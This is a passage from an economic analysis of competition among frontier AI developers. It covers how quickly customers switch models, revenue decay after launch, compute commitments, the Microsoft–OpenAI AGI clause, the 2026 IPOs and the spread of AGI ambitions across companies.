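Popularity with consumers can also lead to sales to businesses. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) says ChatGPT's popularity creates a "powerful flywheel" that brings AI into the workplace. OpenAI has an obvious interest in telling business customers this, but the timing of business adoption is consistent with the claim. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the share of businesses paying for AI jumped after ChatGPT's launch and had passed half by September 2026.

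### How easily customers switch

A buyer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of code. Zhang and colleagues found that a new leading model typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the marketplace, and within the same week for coding applications. But they estimate that half of the eventual shift in traffic takes about five and a half weeks, because buyers have to test the new model on their own work and adapt their software to it.

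Ramp, which sells expense-management software, can see which AI companies its business customers pay. In April 2026, 34.4% of them paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). This was the first time Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Less than three years earlier, in mid-2023, Anthropic's share had been below 1%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*.

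Anthropic must have grown largely through companies that added a second supplier or were buying AI for the first time, rather than by taking customers from OpenAI. About 4% of each company's business customers cancelled every month, and Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* concludes from these similar rates that there was no mass switching between them. Ramp also reports that 52% of the businesses using either company used both. Still, losing 4% of customers every month adds up to about 39% in a year, so both companies have to keep winning new ones to stay the same size.

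Many companies using Microsoft's cloud seem to try several models and then settle on one. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use. Microsoft's cloud mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so this is weak evidence about switching between developers. If the pattern holds more widely, though, a developer whose model comes second in a customer's trial will get very little of that customer's use.

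The evidence on which chatbots consumers use looks contradictory. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported that people were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. The research firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share at 46.4%, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%, according to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives ChatGPT more than four-fifths of visits to six chatbots in September 2026.

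Both estimates can be roughly right. Sensor Tower's shares match each service's users divided by the total for all services, which counts a person with three assistants three times. The other estimate counts how often people use each one. Many people seem to have Gemini as well as ChatGPT but mostly open ChatGPT. Consumers are probably much slower to switch than the programmers on OpenRouter, and a slightly better model may not persuade them.

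### What a better model wins

A leading model on OpenRouter loses half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the loss to newer models from other companies. They examined four developers' most successful models and found that each had faced between 48 and 74 comparable releases by rivals, more than one every two weeks.

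These are shares of total revenue on OpenRouter, which rose about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year. The median model still on sale after a year therefore earned only 8% less in dollars than it had soon after launch. The largest developers' total revenue grew more slowly. If revenue on OpenRouter had grown only as fast as theirs, the same model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

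The study relates the loss to how strongly buyers respond to capability. Let θ be that response, s the model's own share of the market and g the yearly improvement in rival models. Then

share left after a year = e^(−θ(1 − s)g).

Zhang and colleagues estimate that θ is 2.74 and g is 1.03. They measure capability in standard deviations across the models on sale. A typical leading model has 1.6% of the market, which makes the exponent −2.78, so the model keeps about 6% of its original share. A developer with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would keep about 13% of that share after a year.

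The value of θ also means that a model one standard deviation more capable than another, at the same price, gets roughly fifteen times the share. The effect differs between uses:

| Use | Part of classified tokens | Effect on share of one standard deviation more capability | Time for a leading model to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | about 21 times | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | about 8 times | 14 weeks |
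| Science | 10% | about 6 times | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | about 9 times | 29 weeks |
| Law | 1% | about 5 times | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | about 6 times | no measurable loss |
| Trivia | 0.1% | less than 2 times | 37 weeks |

The study uses one capability score for all of these uses, built from a wide range of tests. The score predicts sales in law and science as well as in programming, which is good evidence that general improvement raises sales in many markets at once. Some of the effect could come from other qualities that better models tend to have, such as reliability. Accounting for each developer's changing reputation moved the overall estimate by only 5%.

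Studies differ somewhat on who loses customers when a new model appears. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, with little effect on the use of OpenAI's or Google's models. They looked at the 20 days on either side of the release, whereas Zhang and colleagues added up changes over a year. The four-fifths attributed to rivals also depends on assuming that a model's appeal stays constant once it is six months old. If its appeal is assumed to stay constant only after a year, the figure falls to 53%. Either way, an old model soon loses its customers, and its developer can keep them only by releasing the replacement itself.

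### Better models at the same price

In 2025, buyers used falling prices to get better models. If they had instead bought the same models for less, competition would have rewarded efficiency more than capability. Over two years, the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000. But Demirer and colleagues found that the average price buyers paid stayed close to $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025. Over the same year, the capability of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44, on an index of test scores that runs from 0 to 1.

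Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the owner or its partners, rarely cut the price of an existing model. Prices changed in 1.8% of weeks for closed models and 5.5% for open-weight ones, and a new closed model often started at its predecessor's price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that use responded only weakly to price. It describes customers using closed models for valuable tasks and open-weight models for large volumes of cheap work.

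Sellers have their own reason to encourage customers to use expensive models, even where a cheap one would do. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* points out that Anthropic earns more when customers choose these models and use more tokens, and that the same is true of OpenAI. The article also mentions that Uber's chief technology officer announced that the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. A customer in that position has good reason to send its simpler work to a cheaper model.

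### Whether revenue pays for the next model

A model that loses its market so quickly has to earn back its cost early. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading model's lifetime revenue is about 0.53 to 0.65 times its annualized revenue one month after launch. If 60% of revenue remains after the cost of serving customers, a model needs annualized revenue of at least 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost by that point to break even. For a training run that costs between $100 million and $1 billion, that is roughly $300 million to $3 billion.

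Few products sell like that. Developers can carry on because they make several models from one expensive training run and keep the data, methods and equipment for the next one. This accumulated ability loses about 40% to 50% of its value a year, a much slower decline than that of any single model. But a developer earns money from it only by releasing more models, so a company that stopped releasing them would give up most of what it had already paid for.

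Customers do not yet cover the whole cost. The study examined two developers of closed models whose finances had been reported. In 2025, after paying for the computing that served their users, neither had enough revenue left to cover the value its models had lost, unless one leaves out the cost of OpenAI's free users. Investors had to make up the difference. Spending may also be growing more slowly now. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that businesses using Ramp spent 1.65% more on AI in October 2026 than in September. At that rate, spending would grow about 22% in a year, which is very little for this market. When total spending grows slowly, a developer that needs much more revenue has to take it from competitors.

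Zhang and colleagues also conclude that companies in the race probably invest too little in capability rather than too much. A company that improves its model takes some profit from its rivals, but buyers gain more than the rivals lose, and they don't pay for that gain. The calculation covers only developers and their customers. It leaves out accidents, misuse and harm to anyone else, so it doesn't show whether a faster race is good for society.

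### Open-weight models and distillation

Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. By late 2025, 14 open models each had ten or more companies selling access to them, and those companies had to compete on price, speed and reliability. Demirer and colleagues found open models to be about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar test scores. The open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as closed models like Grok Code Fast 1 became popular. (The paper's introduction says that the share stayed below 30%, which its own monthly figures contradict.)

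A weaker developer can use distillation to catch up. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's developer may have spent heavily on experiments to learn how to get good answers, while the imitator pays mostly for the questions and a smaller training run. A developer can forbid distillation in its terms of service and block suspicious accounts, but it cannot sell access to a model without giving customers examples of its output.

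The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. If a lead brings in an extra $100 million a month, shortening it from twelve months to four reduces its value from $1.2 billion to $400 million. This weakens the incentive to spend on getting ahead. Zhang and colleagues' model gives a similar result. For every AI model in their data, a rival's improvement reduced the profit the owner could expect from improving its own model further.

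But open models also increase what a closed developer would lose by pausing. By the same study's estimate, if all the developers of closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41% of its share in a year to the open-weight alternative. The estimate assumes that open models would keep improving at the usual pace, which is doubtful because distillation requires someone else's stronger model to copy. Even so, a closed developer considering a pause has to think about competitors outside any agreement among the leading companies.

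Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible effect of cheap Chinese models on businesses' adoption of OpenAI or Anthropic, and no broad price cuts in response. It suggests that cheaper models appeal to companies for specific tasks. This gives the leading developers a reason to concentrate on harder work, where customers can't yet get the same quality for a tenth of the price.

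### Coding agents

A coding agent is a model that can read a body of software, write changes, run the program and correct its own mistakes. Programming accounts for about half of the classified traffic on OpenRouter, and coding agents are among its largest customers. Programmers use more capable models than any other group on OpenRouter, with an average capability score of 0.51 in late 2025, compared with 0.32 for translation. They also drop old models fastest. A model that fails halfway through a long programming job can waste all the work before it, whereas a slightly weaker translation is usually still useful.

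Commercial goals and the pursuit of AGI overlap most in coding agents, because AI research involves a lot of programming, from preparing data to running training experiments and analysing the results. A company that builds a better agent for a bank's engineers can also give it to its own staff, who may then finish the next model sooner. Translation and marketing products don't help their makers in this way. Code is also relatively easy to check by running it, so companies can train agents by rewarding them for programs that pass tests.

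How much a coding agent speeds up research depends on how much of the research is programming. If programming takes half of a project's time and an agent makes it five times as fast, the project takes 60% as long. Even an agent that wrote code instantly could only double the project's speed, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run on scarce chips and interpret the results. To speed up research much more, a developer would need an agent that could also do some of this other work. Such an agent would be a more valuable product and much closer to AGI.

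### Where customers pay for other things

Most of what people do with language models doesn't require the best one. In December 2025 the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7, but Demirer and colleagues found that about 90% of tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash became popular in early 2025 because it was fast and cheap, and it seemed to attract new use without drawing customers away from other models. Grok Code Fast 1 also competed on speed and price, and it took the lead in programming, where capability matters most. A company could do good business by offering models that matched last year's capability but were faster and cheaper.

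Buyers do not reliably pay more for more important work either. Those using models for search engine optimisation, which helps websites appear higher in search results, paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens of input, while those doing legal work paid $0.16. Selling to the first group may be more profitable, but it seems unlikely to bring anyone closer to AGI.

Consumer products offer more ways to earn money without a more general model. A chatbot that carries advertisements earns more when people spend longer with it, and its owner may achieve this by making it friendlier or more entertaining. Personalisation can also protect revenue. An assistant that remembers someone's work, family and preferences is more useful to that person, who would have to start again with a competitor. Customers are then less likely to leave for a better model, which reduces the financial reward for general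 capability.

A company's existing products can matter as much as its model's capability in winning customers. Google has nine products with more than a billion users each, and the economist Ajay Agrawal told Fortune that people were moving to Gemini partly because "this capability is baked into everything". Money from advertising or a popular email service can pay for AGI research, as Google's search profits did for years before ChatGPT. But the company has to choose to spend it that way, because its customers are not asking for AGI research.

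### Chips for users or for training

Developers use many of the same chips for inference, which means running a finished model for users, as for training new ones. If a company keeps 60% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, and nearly all of that cost is computing, then each dollar spent on inference brings in $2.50, leaving $1.50 to spend on training. Revenue from inference can therefore pay for training as long as the company can find more chips to buy or rent. When it can't, every chip used to serve customers is unavailable to its researchers, however profitable those customers are. Free users take up chips without bringing in subscription revenue.

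OpenAI complained in late 2024 that it was struggling to find enough computing power to meet demand for ChatGPT. VentureBeat listed a shortage of computing among the threats to Anthropic's lead in 2026, and Ramp reported that Claude's users were experiencing frequent outages. Serving a popular model can thus temporarily delay its successor by using chips needed for research, though the revenue makes it easier to order more chips for later. A developer that limits use of its model saves chips for research but gives competitors a chance to win its users.

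### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

OpenAI had to choose between several of these aims at the end of 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 in November to strong reviews and added it to many of its products on the first day. On 1 December Altman told staff he was declaring a "code red", three years after Google had done so over ChatGPT. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote in a memo that The Information obtained (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

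OpenAI was still well ahead, but it had reason to worry. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. Visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen slightly in November. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of the business market had dropped to 27%, behind Anthropic at 40%. OpenAI disputed the estimate and noted that Menlo was an investor in Anthropic.

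*Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Altman postponed advertising, an expansion of shopping and, to a lesser extent, work on agents, to focus on ChatGPT and the models behind it for eight weeks. He did this even though OpenAI was counting on revenue from the postponed projects to help it break even by 2030. The company was spending more than it earned and hoped to raise another $100 billion. Altman evidently thought that advertising would be worth little if people left for a better chatbot. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that if Google overtook OpenAI "in raw performance", this would basically kill its business of selling model access to developers.

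The products that followed are less clear evidence. In mid-December OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a more generally capable model that returned the company to the top of many tests. But Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that the model had been in progress for months and that the code red had not directly determined its timing, though the extra resources had helped. The image generator OpenAI released a few days later was mostly a response to the popularity of Google's Nano Banana rather than an advance in general capability.

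Improving ChatGPT and doing long-term research can require different things of the same people. An employee who worked on ChatGPT and coding products welcomed the code red, saying that the staff had been "starting to get distracted" by everything else. Employees whose projects had just been postponed may have disagreed. Goldman noted that dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers had already left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, but did not say how many left because of the company's priorities.

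Kahn and colleagues also reported rumours that many of OpenAI's large training runs in 2025 had failed to produce better models. If the rumours were true, OpenAI's most serious problem was in basic research, and moving staff to its main product was unlikely to solve it in eight weeks. Altman was willing to delay work on advertising and shopping, which have little to do with AGI, but also on agents that can carry out long tasks on their own, which are central to it.

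## How investment made slowing down costly

OpenAI could afford to postpone advertising in December 2025 because investors were covering most of its costs. It spent $34 billion that year on revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). ChatGPT's popularity had helped persuade investors to provide funding on this scale. Developers used the funding to order compute years in advance, often under contracts they cannot cancel. A developer that slows down loses revenue and still has to pay for the compute.

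### Microsoft's $13 billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. It was already preparing the 2023 investment in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when Nadella compared Microsoft's position to IBM's. But by the time Microsoft's directors considered the expected return in January 2023, they had seen the public's reaction to ChatGPT. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent them a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on the total investment of $13 billion.

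GeekWire reported from the trial that a footnote to the memo described a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, which would roughly double the return within four years. OpenAI still capped its investors' profits at the time, and the increase probably applied to Microsoft's cap. If so, the $92 billion was closer to a maximum than to a forecast. Nadella confirmed the figures in court but called the investment a "one-way door" and said the return could just as easily have been zero.

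OpenAI removed the limit on Microsoft's returns when it restructured in October 2025. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* puts Microsoft's stake at 27% and OpenAI's value in May 2026 at $852 billion. That made the stake worth about $230 billion on paper, two and a half times the projection in the memo. The article concludes that Nadella invested because he was afraid his company would die without OpenAI. His email didn't go that far, but he did invest to avoid falling behind. The investment turned out to be extremely profitable, which gave other investors good reason to look for the next OpenAI.

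### The AGI clause

Under an unusual term in its 2019 contract with OpenAI, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies defined AGI much as OpenAI's Charter did, by its ability to do economically valuable work, and OpenAI's board would decide when it had been achieved. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes the deal as an exchange in which Microsoft supplied money and computing and accepted that its exclusive rights would end at AGI.

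This gave the two companies opposite interests. If OpenAI declared AGI early, it could sell its best technology without involving its largest investor. Microsoft would want the declaration to come as late as possible, and the definition left much open to dispute.

In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had also agreed to define AGI financially, as systems that could generate $100 billion in profits. OpenAI could end certain agreements with Microsoft only at that point, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. OpenAI expected $4 billion in revenue that year. It did not expect a profit until 2029, according to Digital Watch's *AGI linked to profits in Microsoft and OpenAI agreement*.

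Profit is a poor measure of what a machine can do. A company might earn $100 billion from a decent chatbot with advertisements, while a system that could do nearly any job might fail the test if competitors offered something similar and kept the price down. The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, since it is close to the $92 billion in Smith's memo. It also meant OpenAI would have to become one of the world's most profitable companies before it could use AGI to get free of Microsoft.

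After the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's board could no longer declare AGI without verification by an independent panel of experts. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and to its confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Under the new terms, OpenAI had much less to gain from declaring AGI early.

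On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, both took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The Information reported that the cap was $38 billion. If the 20% applies to all of OpenAI's revenue, OpenAI will reach the cap once it has earned $190 billion.

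OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main commercial partner, seems to have changed more because of Amazon than because of any progress towards AGI. Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own AI chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal, but did not go to court. OpenAI needed more money and compute than one partner would supply, and an exclusive licence made that harder to get. OpenAI would have withheld AGI from Microsoft under the original contract, but under the new one, reaching AGI would not change what it owes Microsoft.

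### What developers owe and what customers have promised

Anthropic's finances are much easier to examine than OpenAI's because it has published a prospectus. On 26 October 2026 it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as American companies must before they sell shares to the public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts for computing services and equipment, together worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion of this, or about 70%, even if it never uses the capacity.

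Other readers of the filing arrived at different totals, evidently because they included different kinds of agreement. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the figure at roughly $800 billion. All of these totals far exceed Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone.

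In June 2026, Anthropic's contracts with customers guaranteed about $10.8 billion of future revenue, a fortieth of what it cannot avoid paying for compute. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of that year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. To meet its compute commitments, Anthropic wrote in the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

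If Anthropic had to pay the $630 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe $63 billion a year, slightly less than its annual revenue would be if every quarter matched the third quarter of 2026. That revenue would cover the payments but leave almost nothing for staff and other costs. Customers also soon leave an old model, so Anthropic would have to keep releasing better ones just to maintain that revenue.

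OpenAI's position is harder. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) put its long-term obligations at more than $1.4 trillion in February. At the end of November, it was earning about $50 billion a year. Even spread over ten years, the obligations would cost nearly three times that much annually. To pay them, OpenAI must find many more customers or sell each one something worth much more, such as an agent that does a large part of an employee's job.

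### A forecast that comes true a year late

Developers order compute early because data centres take a long time to build, and a company that waits until it has the customers may not find chips to serve them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has revenue of $10 billion this year and expects it to triple annually, to $30 billion next year and $90 billion the year after. It therefore signs a contract it cannot cancel, for $60 billion of compute in the year it expects to earn $90 billion. Its other costs that year will be $10 billion, so it expects a profit of $20 billion.

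Growth then comes a year later than the developer forecast. Revenue stays at $10 billion for a year before it starts to triple, so it reaches only $30 billion in the second year. The developer still owes $60 billion for compute and loses $40 billion, four times its revenue when it signed. It was right about the technology and how large the market would become. It may do very well if it can borrow enough to survive another year, but it has to ask for the money when its forecast looks worst.

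The developer could have been more careful and ordered $20 billion of compute, which is enough to serve $30 billion of demand.

| Second-year profit, in billions | Demand arrives on time | Demand arrives a year late |
|---|---|---|
| Orders $60 billion of compute | 90 − 60 − 10 = 20 | 30 − 60 − 10 = −40 |
| Orders $20 billion of compute | 30 − 20 − 10 = 0 | 30 − 20 − 10 = 0 |

Let p be the probability that demand arrives on time. The large order has an expected profit of 20p − 40(1 − p), which is 60p − 40. The small order always breaks even, so the large one is better only if p is above two-thirds.

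Competition makes the large order more attractive. If demand arrives on time and the developer has too little compute, it has to turn customers away. Suppose they move permanently to a rival, which costs the developer $30 billion in later profit. The small order now has an expected result of −30p, so the large order is better whenever 60p − 40 is greater than −30p, or p is above about 44%. A developer that fears losing its customers can therefore sensibly place an order that will probably turn out to be too large.

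A developer that has signed a fixed contract for compute also loses more money from any delay. For example, it might lose $9 billion in revenue by holding back a model for extra safety testing. If it bought compute only as customers needed it, it would save $6 billion on compute and be $3 billion worse off. Under the fixed contract, it would still have to pay for that compute, so it would lose the full $9 billion. It might rent the spare chips to someone else, or give them to its researchers, who would then probably finish the next model sooner.

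Dario Amodei described the same danger in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but he said he could not buy compute on the assumption that this would continue, because being wrong by a year could bankrupt the company. He was choosing an order somewhere between the two in the example. Because a chief executive has to allow for being wrong, a developer's spending can understate how soon he expects powerful AI. By October, Anthropic had nevertheless taken on the commitments in its filing. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments to cover a mistake, far more than the developer in the example, but little more than a quarter of the commitments it could not cancel.

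OpenAI has recently had a milder version of the problem. Its annualized revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November 2026, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Annualized revenue was still almost four times OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025, but the company had planned its spending around even faster growth.

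Investors were also becoming harder to persuade. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion of new money at the lower valuation (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

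### Selling shares to the public

Private investors could not cover these costs indefinitely. Anthropic submitted its first paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, at the start of June 2026. OpenAI followed about a week later, and The Business Times reported in *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) that it might start trading as early as September. OpenAI has since postponed the listing until the first half of 2027. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that by August, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and OpenAI's losses were widening.

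Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Its shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a value of roughly $1.7 trillion.

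That valuation is about 25 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes the cost of paying staff in shares, was 11% of revenue that quarter, so investors were paying about 230 times annualized profit. Investors pay that much because they expect the business to grow. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, argues that valuations like these put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI to keep offering better models. She also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, and says that leading developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that spending.

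In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to use its own models to improve the next ones, in a cycle he calls recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect them from lawsuits if the shares fall, so a warning there is weaker evidence than a forecast. But this warning concerns Anthropic's basic strategy, since the company was telling prospective shareholders that it needs AI capable of doing AI research to stay in business.

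Those shareholders have very little legal power to hurry Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its work affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the general votes through a single special share. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors.

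An ordinary investor who wanted Anthropic to skip a safety test could therefore do little except sell their shares. If many investors sold, the share price would fall, making it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep employees who hold shares. Cloud companies have a stronger claim, because Anthropic has to pay them regardless of what its directors think is best for humanity.

### A bubble, or ordinary demand for computing

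Much of this spending may have been a mistake. Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025) that building larger language models had nearly stopped producing better ones and that a speculative bubble was about to burst. He considers AGI an ill-defined idea, perhaps useful mainly for persuading financiers to invest.

Storm set out the commercial side of the case in *Russell's Teapot*, a 2026 essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Developers sell subscriptions for a fixed monthly price, such as $20 or $200, so subscribers use the models as much as they can. The fees do not cover the cost of serving them. Developers cannot charge more because Chinese competitors offer similar models for less. They could charge by use instead, but customers would not know the price of a task until the model had finished it, which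 would put many of them off. Storm concludes that no AI company has a feasible path to profit.

Using another economist's estimate of the effect on productivity, he also estimates that AI will add $2.9 trillion to American output between 2025 and 2035, while the industry invests $4.5 trillion. This excludes foreign customers and anything the investment earns after 2035, and the result depends heavily on the productivity estimate. Still, it illustrates how a technology can be widely used without its investors recovering their money.

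Some customers are disappointed too. A survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain found that 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Altman called concern about the cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Some of the demand is also circular. When Amazon invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys computing from Amazon, part of Amazon's money comes back to it as sales, which are poor evidence of demand from outside the industry.

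Anthropic's accounts contradict much of Storm's commercial argument. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, which he expected customers to resist. The number of businesses paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in late 2025, and more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. It reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but almost all of it came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares. Excluding that revaluation and some other items, mainly stock-based pay, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

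Storm's technical argument has held up less well, because he based it on the failures of GPT-5 and other 2025 models, and the models of 2026 are far more capable. OpenAI's finances fit his account better than Anthropic's do. Anthropic's results do not settle whether its shares are in a bubble, because a profitable company can still be worth much less than investors have paid for it.

Another objection is that companies don't need to believe in AGI to build data centres. Cloud companies can rent chips to any business. Anthropic's suppliers get paid as long as it has the money, whether it builds AGI or a better accounting assistant.

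This explains the suppliers' behaviour well, but explains less of what developers do with the chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. A company that was only meeting existing demand would have spent more on serving customers than on research. Competition for customers could still explain the research spending, even if the company had no belief in AGI.

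The best reply to both objections is that the pressure depends on the contracts rather than on anyone's beliefs. Anthropic would owe the same $441 billion if Amodei stopped believing in AGI tomorrow, and better models would still be its most obvious way to earn the money. Even Storm's bubble argument gives the idea of AGI a role in raising money, because he says the whole cycle of overinvestment rests on promises of imminent superintelligence.

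If he is right about the bubble, though, the pressure will not last. Investors would stop covering the gap between developers' revenue and spending, and developers would have to slow down. Until then, a developer running short of money has more reason than anyone to hurry, because it needs something impressive to show the next investor.

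## How more companies came to name AGI as their goal

In 2022 many people regarded the possibility of AGI as a fringe idea, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were unusual in working towards it. By the end of 2025, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and DeepSeek had all named AGI as a goal or set up a team to pursue it. Some had moved on to superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. The companies wanted both ChatGPT's customers and the few researchers who knew how to build such models.

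### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Elon Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, after hinting for months that he wanted to build an alternative to ChatGPT, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). The company's stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Two days later, Musk said the plan was "to build a good AGI" and that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reported that xAI had no products at the time and a staff of 12, including Musk, most of whom had worked for Google or DeepMind.

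That March, Musk had signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development. Kyle Kosic, a new employee of his who came from OpenAI, thought the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities". OpenAI's founders had expressed a similar concern about Google in 2015. In 2024 xAI raised billions of dollars and built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis.

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion within three months. By April 2025 it still had nothing to sell, but investors valued it at $32 billion because of Sutskever's reputation and the company's goal.

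### Meta's change of mind

Before ChatGPT, Meta's product teams mostly wanted AI for specific tasks, such as recommending posts or finding fake accounts. Jerome Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI work until the summer of 2022, dismissed AGI as "technobabble" (Kahn, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*).

On 18 January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that "the next generation of services requires building full general intelligence". He argued that a good assistant for consumers, businesses or video creators would need to reason, plan, write code and remember, so Meta might as well build one system that could do all of it. According to The Verge's interview with him, excerpted by OODA Loop, he had no date for AGI or exact definition of it. But he moved FAIR, Meta's long-established research laboratory, into the same part of the company as the team building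 AI products, and said that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. He also promised to "open source it responsibly" so that everyone could benefit, VentureBeat reported.

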